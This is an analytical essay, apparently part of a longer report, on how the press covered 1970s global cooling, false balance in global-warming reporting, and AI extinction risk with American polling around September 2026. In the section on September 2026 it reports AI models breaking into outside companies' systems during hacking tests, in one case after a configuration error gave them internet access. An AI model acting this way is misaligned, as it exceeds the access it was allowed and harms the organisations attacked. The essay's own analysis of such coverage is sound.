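The Newsweek article is the most famous of the four, though it ran on page 64 and, as Scientific American's *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be* points out, was only nine paragraphs long. Its author, Peter Gwynne, wrote that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that the cooling would reduce farm output for the rest of the century. People often assume he meant they were unanimous about a coming ice age, but in the previous sentence he noted that they disagreed about the cooling's cause and extent.

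Gwynne attributed the predictions to unnamed meteorologists and "pessimists", not to any of the four scientists he named. J. Murray Mitchell, George Kukla and Reid Bryson supplied measurements and comparisons with the past, and James McQuigg, a government climate specialist, warned that food production had become more sensitive to the weather.

Later writers have made Newsweek's article more dramatic than it was. In a Longreads essay about how opponents of climate science have used the article, El-Hai (2017) reports that Gwynne called meteorologists almost unanimous that the planet was getting colder and warned of shipping lanes blocked by ice. The article does not mention shipping lanes.

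Time went further than Newsweek, reporting that the world had cooled by about 2.7°F (1.5°C) since the 1940s and conceding only that the figure was "at best an estimate". Douglas put the fall at 0.6°C in the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the cooling took place. The only forecaster Time named, Donald Gilman of the National Weather Service, thought the trend might be temporary, but his view appeared on the second page, well after the opening mention of "climatological Cassandras".

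Douglas wrote the most careful of the three news stories. C. C. Wallén of the World Meteorological Organization told him that the cooling was real but that scientists knew too little about its causes to extrapolate from it. Peterson and colleagues quote that remark but leave out what Wallén said next, that the cooling had been large and consistent enough that it "will not soon be reversed". That forecast was wrong. The estimate of half a degree of warming from carbon dioxide by 2000 came from Stephen Schneider and was close to the warming that occurred. Douglas also reported that climatologists could not agree whether the overall human effect would be heating or cooling.

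*National Geographic* showed its readers most clearly how divided the field was. Bryson expected dust and smoke from a growing population to cool the planet. Willi Dansgaard of the University of Copenhagen thought Europe might get cooler, but cautioned that pollution could completely change that outlook. Mitchell thought carbon dioxide might already be having a warming effect. Wallace Broecker of Columbia University said the world could be about to enter several decades of rapid warming.

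Headlines could be more definite than the stories beneath them. *A stroll through the New York Times Archives*, a list compiled by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against climate regulation, includes the headline and first paragraph of Sullivan's May story. Part of the headline reads "a Major Cooling Widely Considered to Be Inevitable", but in the first paragraph Sullivan wrote only that the climate was changing and that scientists were debating in which direction and why.

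The August story opened with two journal articles that questioned the widely publicised predictions of a worsening climate. One was probably Broecker's *Climatic change* (1975), which *Science* had published six days earlier. Broecker argued that if human-made dust was unimportant, pronounced warming from carbon dioxide would replace the cooling within a decade or so. In February 1976 Sullivan reported that two authorities on climate had called predictions of an impending ice age irresponsible, and in July 1977 his story on the danger of burning more coal made the front page. A regular reader of *The New York Times* would have seen both sides, though perhaps months apart.

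### Centuries that read like decades

Several writers switched between timescales without making this clear. Geologists had good evidence that an ice age would come eventually, and meteorologists had good evidence of three decades of cooling. To a geologist, "soon" can mean a few thousand years, but a reader who read both facts in one article could easily conclude that the cooling was the start of the ice age.

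In Newsweek's article, for example, Gwynne reported Bryson's point that the Earth had been only about seven degrees colder in the great ice ages than in its warmest eras, and that the recent decline had taken it a sixth of the way there. The article gives no date for an ice age, but a reader told that this decline took thirty years could calculate that one was about 150 years away. That estimate is worthless because it assumes that the cooling would continue at the same rate, which nobody in the article claimed. The article's figures are also inconsistent, since a sixth of seven degrees is about 1.2 degrees, more than twice the half-degree drop between 1945 and 1968 that Gwynne had reported a paragraph earlier.

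*Time* reported that a 1 per cent fall in the sunlight reaching the ground could send the planet into another ice age "within only a few hundred years". *Science Digest* had published a piece in 1973 called "Brace yourself for another Ice Age". The headline suggested a more immediate threat than the article, which explained further down that "soon" meant anything from two centuries to 2,000 years and that nobody then alive would see it.

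Popular books were worse. In a 1979 review of one, the climate scientist William Kellogg wrote that its author had "blurred his timescales cleverly", so that an ice age seemed possible in a decade or so. Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976) predicted that cooling could cause billions of deaths by 2050. Bryson wrote in its preface that he could accept very few of the book's pages without questioning their accuracy or balance. Books and films also covered warming. The 1975 book *Hothouse Earth* described both polar ice caps melting, and the 1973 film *Soylent Green* was set in a 2022 world that the greenhouse effect had dried up.

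### Cold winters and failed harvests

Andrew Revkin, a former *New York Times* science reporter, called reporters' dependence on fresh events "the tyranny of the news peg". A blizzard or a famine is such an event, unlike a temperature trend of a few tenths of a degree over thirty years.

George and Helena Kukla found from satellite data that snow and ice cover in the Northern Hemisphere had jumped by 12 per cent in 1971, and the winters of 1972 and 1973 were unusually severe in Asia and parts of North America. Harvests were failing at the same time. Schneider told readers of a Caltech magazine that world food production had been growing by about 3 per cent a year, with 2 points going to feed more people and 1 to richer diets. In 1972 it fell by about 1 per cent, which left the world almost 4 per cent short of what it needed.

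Some scientists drew the connection themselves. Roberts wrote in *A New World Climate Norm?* that the bad weather of 1972 might be the first of a long series of poor crop years. The Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare told Time that the world could not sustain its population through more than three consecutive years like 1972. Food was a real and urgent worry, which helps explain the stories, and both Time and Newsweek gave it more weight than a possible ice age. Time's writer told readers near the end, "There is a peril more immediate than the prospect of another ice age."

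A theory about winds let reporters link almost any odd weather to cooling. In warm periods, Douglas explained, strong westerly winds cross the temperate zones and keep the weather fairly even. In cooler periods they break up into smaller, weaker cells that can sit over one region for months, so some places get long cold spells while others get droughts or unseasonable warmth. Time therefore listed both cold winters in the American West and the mildest winters in memory in New England as signs of the same upheaval. Newsweek added a tornado outbreak and a slight warming at the equator. Readers couldn't check the theory against their own weather, since a cold winter and a mild one both counted in its favour.

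The news peg also determined when people heard about the subject. A later cold winter prompted Time to return to it in *Forecast*, though the weather was not evidence for either cooling or warming. The article quoted Kukla, whose snow measurements had supported the 1974 story. This time he told readers not to start worrying about an ice age just because they had snow in their driveways. The article also set out the case for warming, joked that warming might appeal to people who were shivering, and concluded that it would take time and more research to settle the question.

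### How typical were these articles?

El-Hai writes that "scores" of similar articles appeared during the 1970s and names ten publications, including *Fortune*, *Popular Science* and *The Christian Science Monitor*. This shows that *Newsweek* was not alone. But he gives no figure for stories about warming or stories that gave both views, so we can't tell what share of climate stories predicted cooling.

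No systematic count of the decade's coverage appears to exist. Peterson and colleagues, who counted 7 journal papers on cooling and 44 on warming, decided there were too many newspaper articles to assess. They described the magazine pieces that people cite most often, which are likely to be among the most alarming, since critics of climate science had reason to pick them. The nearest thing to a count is by the Business & Media Institute, which is part of the conservative Media Research Center and on the other side of the argument from Peterson. It examined print coverage back to the late 1800s and concluded that several major publications had reported three or even four different climate changes since 1895.

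Weart notes that in 1939 *Time* told its readers that old men who remembered harder winters were right and that the world was growing warmer, at least for the time being. In 1974 the same magazine asked whether another ice age was on its way. Temperatures had risen until about 1940 and then fallen, so the magazine described the recent past correctly both times. Its mistake in 1974 was to let readers think that the trend of the past thirty years would continue for the next thirty.

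Anyone with machine-readable archives could now do a proper count of 1970s climate stories. *Actors, Frames and Arguments* (2026) used language models to examine who speaks about climate in financial news and what they argue, drawing on 980,061 Dow Jones newswire articles from 2000 to 2023. It estimated that about 95 per cent of the articles it selected were relevant and that it had found about 92 per cent of the relevant ones. Until someone does the same for the 1970s, we can say that cooling stories were common and that some were alarming, but not whether they outnumbered other climate stories.

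In *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (Inside Science, 2014), Gwynne wrote that he had been "over-enthusiastic" in places. He said that climate science did not justify the link he had suggested between cooling and tornadoes, and that little research supported his prediction about food. He didn't disown the whole story, because some scientists of the time had published reasons to expect cooling. Gavin Schmidt of NASA, whom he interviewed, thought parts of the story were still sound, and said that the articles of the time had combined separate lines of research into the cooling, pollution and the ice ages.

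Schmidt put some of the blame on his fellow scientists. He said they seldom spend much time telling reporters what their research does *not* mean, so reporters who want the bigger picture fill it in themselves.

### Equal time for unequal sides

By the 1990s the press was making a different mistake, which critics call false balance. To be fair on a disputed subject, journalists usually quote both sides and give them about the same space. This works well for an election, but on a scientific question it can mislead, because a reader who sees one scientist on each side will tend to assume that the field is evenly split, even if 95 in 100 agree. Reporters often do this because they have neither the time nor the training to check which side is right.

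The best-known measurement comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. Maxwell Boykoff, now of the Media and Climate Change Observatory, and Jules Boykoff searched for "global warming" in *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1988 to 2002. They excluded opinion pieces and letters, which left 3,543 news articles, and drew a sample of 636. In a pilot test, the two of them coded articles separately and agreed 93 per cent of the time. Of the 636 articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming:

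| How the article treated human causes | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Presented only the case for them** | 20 | 5.9% |
| **Gave both sides but emphasised human causes** | 120 | 35.3% |
| **Gave both sides roughly equal attention** | 179 | 52.6% |
| **Gave both sides but emphasised doubt** | 21 | 6.2% |

People often quote the result as "53 per cent of articles were balanced", but that is the share of the 340 articles that addressed the cause of warming. The share of all 636 sampled articles is 28 per cent, because nearly half did not address the cause. The 28 per cent figure is a better guide to how often a newspaper reader would have met false balance, and the 53 per cent figure to how reporters covered the cause when they addressed it.

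In 1988 and 1989 most of the articles emphasised the human contribution to warming, but from 1990 balanced accounts took over. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. An earlier study they cite found that in 1989 and 1990 government officials overtook scientists as the people newspapers quoted most on the subject. A typical story from 1995 set the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by the sea, against the views of an astrophysicist at a London forecasting company. The astrophysicist predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the theory of human-made warming as the scientific gaffe of the century.

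Some of this was deliberate. In 1998 *The New York Times* obtained a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit and train scientists who shared the industry's views. The plan had a media budget of $600,000, and one measure of its success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

Boykoff and Boykoff's study probably overstates the problem in the early years it covers. It compares every year's coverage with the consensus that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change represents, but the panel did not report signs of human influence until 1995. Giving doubters a good deal of space was closer to the state of the science in 1991 than in 2001.

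Their second measure has a bigger weakness. Of 367 articles about how to respond to warming, 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. But whether to tax coal or wait for better technology depends on costs and values as well as physics, so scientists' agreement about the cause of warming doesn't oblige a newspaper to treat the political argument as settled.

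### What readers make of it

In *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, Corbett and Durfee (2004) tested whether such choices affect readers. In March 2002 they gave 209 students at the University of Utah one of four versions of a news story about a real finding that part of the Antarctic ice sheet was getting thicker. One version included a paragraph in which other scientists disputed the finding. Another included a paragraph of context, which said that most earlier studies had found the ice thinning. A third included both paragraphs. The control version included neither and had background facts about glaciers to keep the length similar. The students then rated how certain global warming was according to the story, on a scale from 1 to 6.

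| Version | Readers | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither paragraph** | 53 | 2.7 |
| **Controversy only** | 54 | 3.1 |
| **Both** | 51 | 3.7 |
| **Context only** | 51 | 4.1 |

One paragraph of context raised the rating by 1.4 points over the control version, a large effect for such a small change. A newspaper can add such a paragraph with almost no effort, though a reporter who doesn't cover science full time may not know enough to write one.

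Corbett and Durfee also conclude that controversy reduced readers' sense of certainty, but their figures don't support this. The version with controversy alone scored slightly higher than the control, though the difference was too small to be reliable. This is probably because the Antarctic finding in their story seemed to count against global warming, so the scientists who disputed it were in effect defending the mainstream view. In the newspapers that Boykoff and Boykoff studied, the dissenters were usually attacking that view. The experiment is good evidence for the value of context, but it does not test the usual kind of false balance.

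### Who gets quoted

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (2019), Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling compared how often 386 prominent contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language articles. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles overall, but only 1 per cent more in mainstream outlets. Much of their extra visibility therefore came from blogs and other newer outlets, although nearly equal visibility in the mainstream press is still far from the balance of opinion among scientists.

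The study drew heavy criticism, some of it from people on the list, who objected that it lumped working academics together with campaigners and could serve as a blacklist. The method was also a problem, because the team chose the contrarians largely from lists of people known for speaking out against mainstream climate science, but chose the scientists for how often other researchers cited them. People chosen for speaking in public will naturally appear in the media more than people chosen for their research. A mention also isn't necessarily an endorsement, because an article may name a contrarian to rebut him.

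Rachel Wetts avoided part of this difficulty in a 2020 study by starting with press releases, which let her compare groups that had all sought attention. She found that national newspapers were about twice as likely to cover a release opposing action on climate change as one supporting it. But the releases she studied ended in 2013 and were mostly about policy, where newspapers have better reason to report opposition.

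### Has false balance declined?

Coverage has become more accurate on the narrow question of whether humans are causing the warming. Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and others repeated the 2004 study in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), using 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 90 per cent of the articles represented the human contribution accurately. Those that didn't were concentrated in a few conservative papers, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*.

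The two studies cover different newspapers, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to come from the choice of newspapers alone. The new sample also begins around the year when, according to Weart, American news media caught up with the science.

In the 1970s some reporters presented a forecast that few specialists made as a general warning, while in the 1990s others presented a conclusion that most specialists had reached as one side of a debate. A reader who learned from the first mistake to discount alarming stories would have been more likely to be misled by the second. In both cases it would have helped if reporters had stated how many of the relevant scientists held each view and what timescale it covered. Context of this kind influenced the students in Corbett and Durfee's study.

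## AI risk in the news and in opinion polls

AI is in the news for many reasons, so more coverage does not necessarily mean more warnings of catastrophe. In the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, extinction and loss of human control were a small part of press coverage of AI. They became headline news in September 2026, and pollsters asked Americans about AI in at least seven national surveys between 13 September and 5 October.

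### Which harms the press reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how often news outlets in 27 countries reported different kinds of harm from AI. They searched GDELT for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms, and kept only those from national news outlets with a rating for political bias. They could open only about a quarter of these articles, 42,853 in total, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

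GPT-4o then picked out 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm and assigned each harm to a category. Two of the researchers had developed the categories by labelling 1,060 harms by hand. The team reported results for the six categories that the model recognised well enough:

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Societal** | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
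| **Legal and rights-related** | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| **Cognitive** | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| **Content safety** | Sexual abuse images, violent material | 8.3% |
| **Existential** | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| **Environmental** | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

An article could be counted in more than one row. The 7.2 per cent comes to about 1,180 articles, or about one in 36 of the 42,853 articles on AI.

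The figure is rough because the model was only moderately good at sorting harms. "Well enough" meant that it found at least 70 per cent of the examples the researchers had put in a category. If it missed 30 per cent of the existential harms and made no false matches, the true share would be about 10 per cent, and any false matches would lower it. Either way, the press in this period wrote far more about jobs, elections and privacy than about the end of humanity.

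Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harms and left-leaning ones in 6.8 per cent. The share was 9.0 per cent in Europe and 6.7 per cent in North America.

Allaham and colleagues also studied six countries, sorting 12,385 articles that reported harms into a different set of categories. These came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 published classifications of AI risk. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was the most common category in Britain, Australia, India and Israel, while economic, social and environmental damage was the most common in the United States and South Africa.

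Some of these categories cover very different concerns. In the American articles, right-leaning outlets gave more attention to malicious use than any other group did, but much of it concerned the government making AI "woke". In the same category, left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right material. About 20 per cent of American articles mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems. In left-leaning outlets this often meant a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break, while in right-leaning ones it could mean the annihilation of humankind. The 20 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how much of the coverage concerned extinction.

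The team also compared the news with the research documents behind the MIT repository. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the research, where 71 per cent of documents mentioned it. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the research but was more prominent in the news. Researchers put more emphasis on failures of the systems themselves, while journalists favoured harms that people could already see. Only the rankings are worth comparing, because researchers who classify risks try to list them all, whereas a news story usually covers one or two. The documents come from people who study risk, so they don't show what AI researchers in general consider important.

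Both studies end in October 2024 and combine almost three years of coverage into single figures, so they can't show whether extinction took up a growing share of AI news. Finding out would require sorting each year's coverage separately, with the same rules, and continuing through 2026. The studies also share a database, a period and most of their methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be from separate teams.

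### How September 2026 unfolded

The September warnings followed a summer of security incidents. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access during similar tests. In August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out its next model reaching the most dangerous level on the company's own scale for hacking ability.

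Calls for caution had also begun before September. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* describes a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed it. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports that on 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and is hard to control.

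On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, announcing it in posts on X dated the next day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wanted the companies to coordinate, perhaps through a temporary ban on making models more capable. His posts got tens of millions of views within hours, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026).

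A reply from inside the company made the story bigger. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 9 September, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said he considered the risk from current models low, which a headline could easily leave out.

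By 12 September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would help China, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington to demand tougher control of AI. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

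Each of these events gave reporters a reason to cover AI risk, as the drought of 1988 had for global warming. The break-ins are better evidence than the drought was, because they show AI systems acting outside the limits people had set. But breaking into a company's servers is far less severe than killing everyone. The resignation and the replies added no technical evidence, but the public learned from them what some insiders believed.

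People at Anthropic had given similar warnings before. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, wrote in a letter when he left in February that the world was in peril.

Computertrends, citing The Next Web, cautioned that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Many researchers put the risk far lower, and some put it at zero because they don't expect the sudden leap in ability on which the warnings depend. His figure is also high compared with those of specialist forecasters. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a less severe catastrophe at 5 per cent over the much longer period to 2050. As noted earlier, Yann LeCun blamed the incidents on poor design and supervision.

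Other doubters questioned the motives behind the warnings. Some people on X suspected that Coxon's posts were part of a publicity campaign for regulation, though ASCII.jp found no independent evidence that any political group or funder had organised them. Some of the public also believes the wider charge that companies promote fear to make their products seem powerful. In a poll taken a few days later, 26 per cent of Americans called such warnings from AI executives a marketing strategy, while about half thought the executives sincerely believed them, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

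### What pollsters asked about catastrophe

Public First, a London research firm, conducted that poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September in the United States and five other countries. Three other polls, from the year before and the weeks after, asked Americans about much the same danger. Android Central reported one that YouGov conducted for Yahoo. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented another, for the magazine The Argument. The latest of the four is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

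| Dates | Poll and American sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | YouGov for Yahoo | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| **29 May to 3 June 2026** | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| **13 to 15 September 2026** | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% almost certain, significant or moderate |
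| **24 to 27 September 2026** | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the apparent halving of fear over the winter in these figures, and of its near tripling afterwards, probably comes from differences in the wording of the questions. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so a question about concern will usually produce a higher figure than one about likelihood.

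People also use words like "likely" loosely. In an earlier YouGov poll on the causes of human extinction, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 per cent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 per cent of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expect aliens to wipe out humanity, so many respondents probably take "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

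The polls also show hopes that are missing from headlines. In the October 2025 poll, 60 per cent of people thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change, a larger share than expected it to destroy humanity. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have given both answers.

### Why "moderate risk" is not a probability

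In the Politico poll, according to The Blaze, 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Most reports quoted the sum of these three answers, 63 per cent. The 72news.ru article *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent no threat.

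None of these descriptions has a number attached, so three people who all put the chance at 5 per cent could choose "very small", "moderate" and "significant". The list also has no option between "moderate" and "very small", so anyone who thinks the risk is small has to overstate or understate it.

The comparison with experts depends on where "moderate" begins. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of AI researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave it at least 25 per cent. The researchers look nearly as worried as the American public if "moderate" starts at 10 per cent, but less than half as worried if it starts at 25 per cent. Neither survey provides a basis for choosing between these thresholds. A pollster could solve the problem by asking the public for a percentage or by offering researchers the same list of descriptions.

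"Almost certain" is easier to interpret, since few people would use it for a chance below 90 per cent. An average of 12 per cent across the six countries chose it, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), which also warned that the poll was not a scientific estimate of the danger. This suggests that a minority of the public is far more pessimistic than most experts, though some respondents may have picked the strongest answer to express dislike of AI.

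The meaning of the results changed again as outlets repeated them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure leaves out people who see a very small risk, who also think AI could do so, and including them would raise it to 78 per cent. 72news.ru reported that 50.8 per cent of people in Britain saw such risks, but that was the share who wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI. Cumhuriyet reported that a third of Americans answered "moderate", when about a quarter did.

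Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* pointed out that majority opinion is not a good guide to the truth on this question. The poll is good evidence of public mood, whether or not the danger is real.

### How many people want AI to slow down?

Poll questions about the pace of AI also measure unease. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026 with their exact wording. One is an AP-NORC survey reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

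| Dates in 2026 | Poll and sample | What it asked | Share who wanted a slower pace or a stop, or thought AI too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 to 26 January** | Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| **16 to 18 September** | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of development | 55% |
| **24 to 27 September** | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |
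| **24 to 28 September** | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| **2 to 5 October** | Economist/YouGov, 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to choose caution by describing the systems as "powerful" and proposing a stop or slowdown only until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS gave no reason and did not suggest that the restriction would end. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent wanted to stop completely, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll.

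People may support slower AI development for reasons other than fear of extinction. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but even more worry that people will misuse it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. People could also want slower development to protect jobs. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting American workers a priority, and a similar share wanted the same for keeping AI under human control.

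Opinion in other countries was similar. Politico polled 12,407 people in six countries, and support for a pause ranged from 45.1 per cent in Germany to 50.8 per cent in Britain. So American opinion was not just a reaction to an American political argument, although most of the September news came from AI companies in the United States.

### Did the public become more worried?

During two years of rapid progress in AI, Americans' concern that it would cause human extinction fell and then returned to about its earlier level. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the share was 43 per cent. YouGov (2025) found that it was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43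 per cent that June.

By September 2026 liberals and conservatives had moved apart. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about the end of humanity had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 to 44. Conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried in 2023. Right-leaning outlets also gave existential risk a little more of their coverage in those years, but a three-point gap in a poll is too small to support a link between the two.

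Party politics probably accounts for some of the later split, since Trump has backed fast development and Democrats have attacked him for resisting regulation. But the figures are more than two years apart, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the events of September. The Politico poll also found more agreement than YouGov's figures suggest. The same share of Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters, 17 per cent, chose "almost certainly". The gap appeared in the milder answers, with about 60 per cent of Trump voters and 70 per cent of Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

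Two polls each asked the same question shortly before and after the surge of attention, though neither question was about extinction. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. If the August sample was about the same size, however, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already described American views of AI as souring in March.

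Other evidence suggests a larger change. In the survey of 18 to 21 September used in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The share of registered voters who thought AI was moving too quickly was 12 points higher in the October poll by The Economist and YouGov than in January's Fox News poll. Some of that rise may be real, but the Fox poll asked about the use of AI and the other asked about its advance.

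Pollsters tend to start asking about a subject once it is already in the news, so few polls measure opinion beforehand. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could help fill this gap. It put a core set of questions to about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again in June and July, and both waves ended before Coxon resigned. Another wave with the same questions would be a much better test than comparing polls from different firms.

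The events of September may have changed how much priority people give to AI more than how dangerous they think it is. In The Argument's poll, taken in May and June, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI. People's views on climate change show a similar gap between worry and priority. Some of the voters who expected extinction may not have meant that answer very seriously, and others may have thought that a vote would make no difference.

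### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers then compared how worried each group was about different dangers.

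In a study published in April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe. The Quinnipiac poll is consistent with these results, since more people feared misuse by humans than autonomous AI even after weeks of news about extinction.

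The experiments tested how a few headlines affect readers' thinking. Hilgartner and Bosk expected problems to compete for newspaper space and legislative time, and the experiments could not test whether stories about extinction take either away from present harms. Coverage from 2022 to 2024 showed little sign of such crowding out, as articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risks by seven to one. September 2026 may have been different, but these averages end two years earlier.

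### Did expert opinion move when attention did?

We could learn something about the evidence from the September surge in attention if it happened because experts had become more worried, but we would learn mainly about the news if their views hadn't changed. The large expert surveys described earlier were done too early to show which was the case. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given its catastrophe forecasts by June 2026, before the July incidents. The small Cybernews poll in October was done after the surge, but it asked different people different questions, so comparing its results with the earlier ones wouldn't show whether experts' views had changed.

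Public statements by insiders suggest that many were worried before the public took notice. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement dates from July. Computertrends reports that several thousand employees of AI laboratories signed an open letter for a "managed slowdown" after the Hugging Face break-in, and Hubinger's reply to Coxon described a belief that he and his colleagues already held. Coxon claimed that some executives and senior researchers spoke carefully in public but expressed fear in private. If he was right, what insiders were willing to say changed more in September than what they thought. But people who sign letters or reply to a colleague's resignation are not a representative sample of the field, and researchers who were not worried had less reason to say so.

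A proper test would ask the institute's panellists the June questions again. A small rise in the median alone would not show that publicity had influenced them, because they had also learned about the break-ins and seen new models since then. The panellists would need to say why they had changed their estimates, and ideally some would have answered in August, after the incidents but before Coxon resigned.

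## Past alarms checked in hindsight: did coverage predict which were true?

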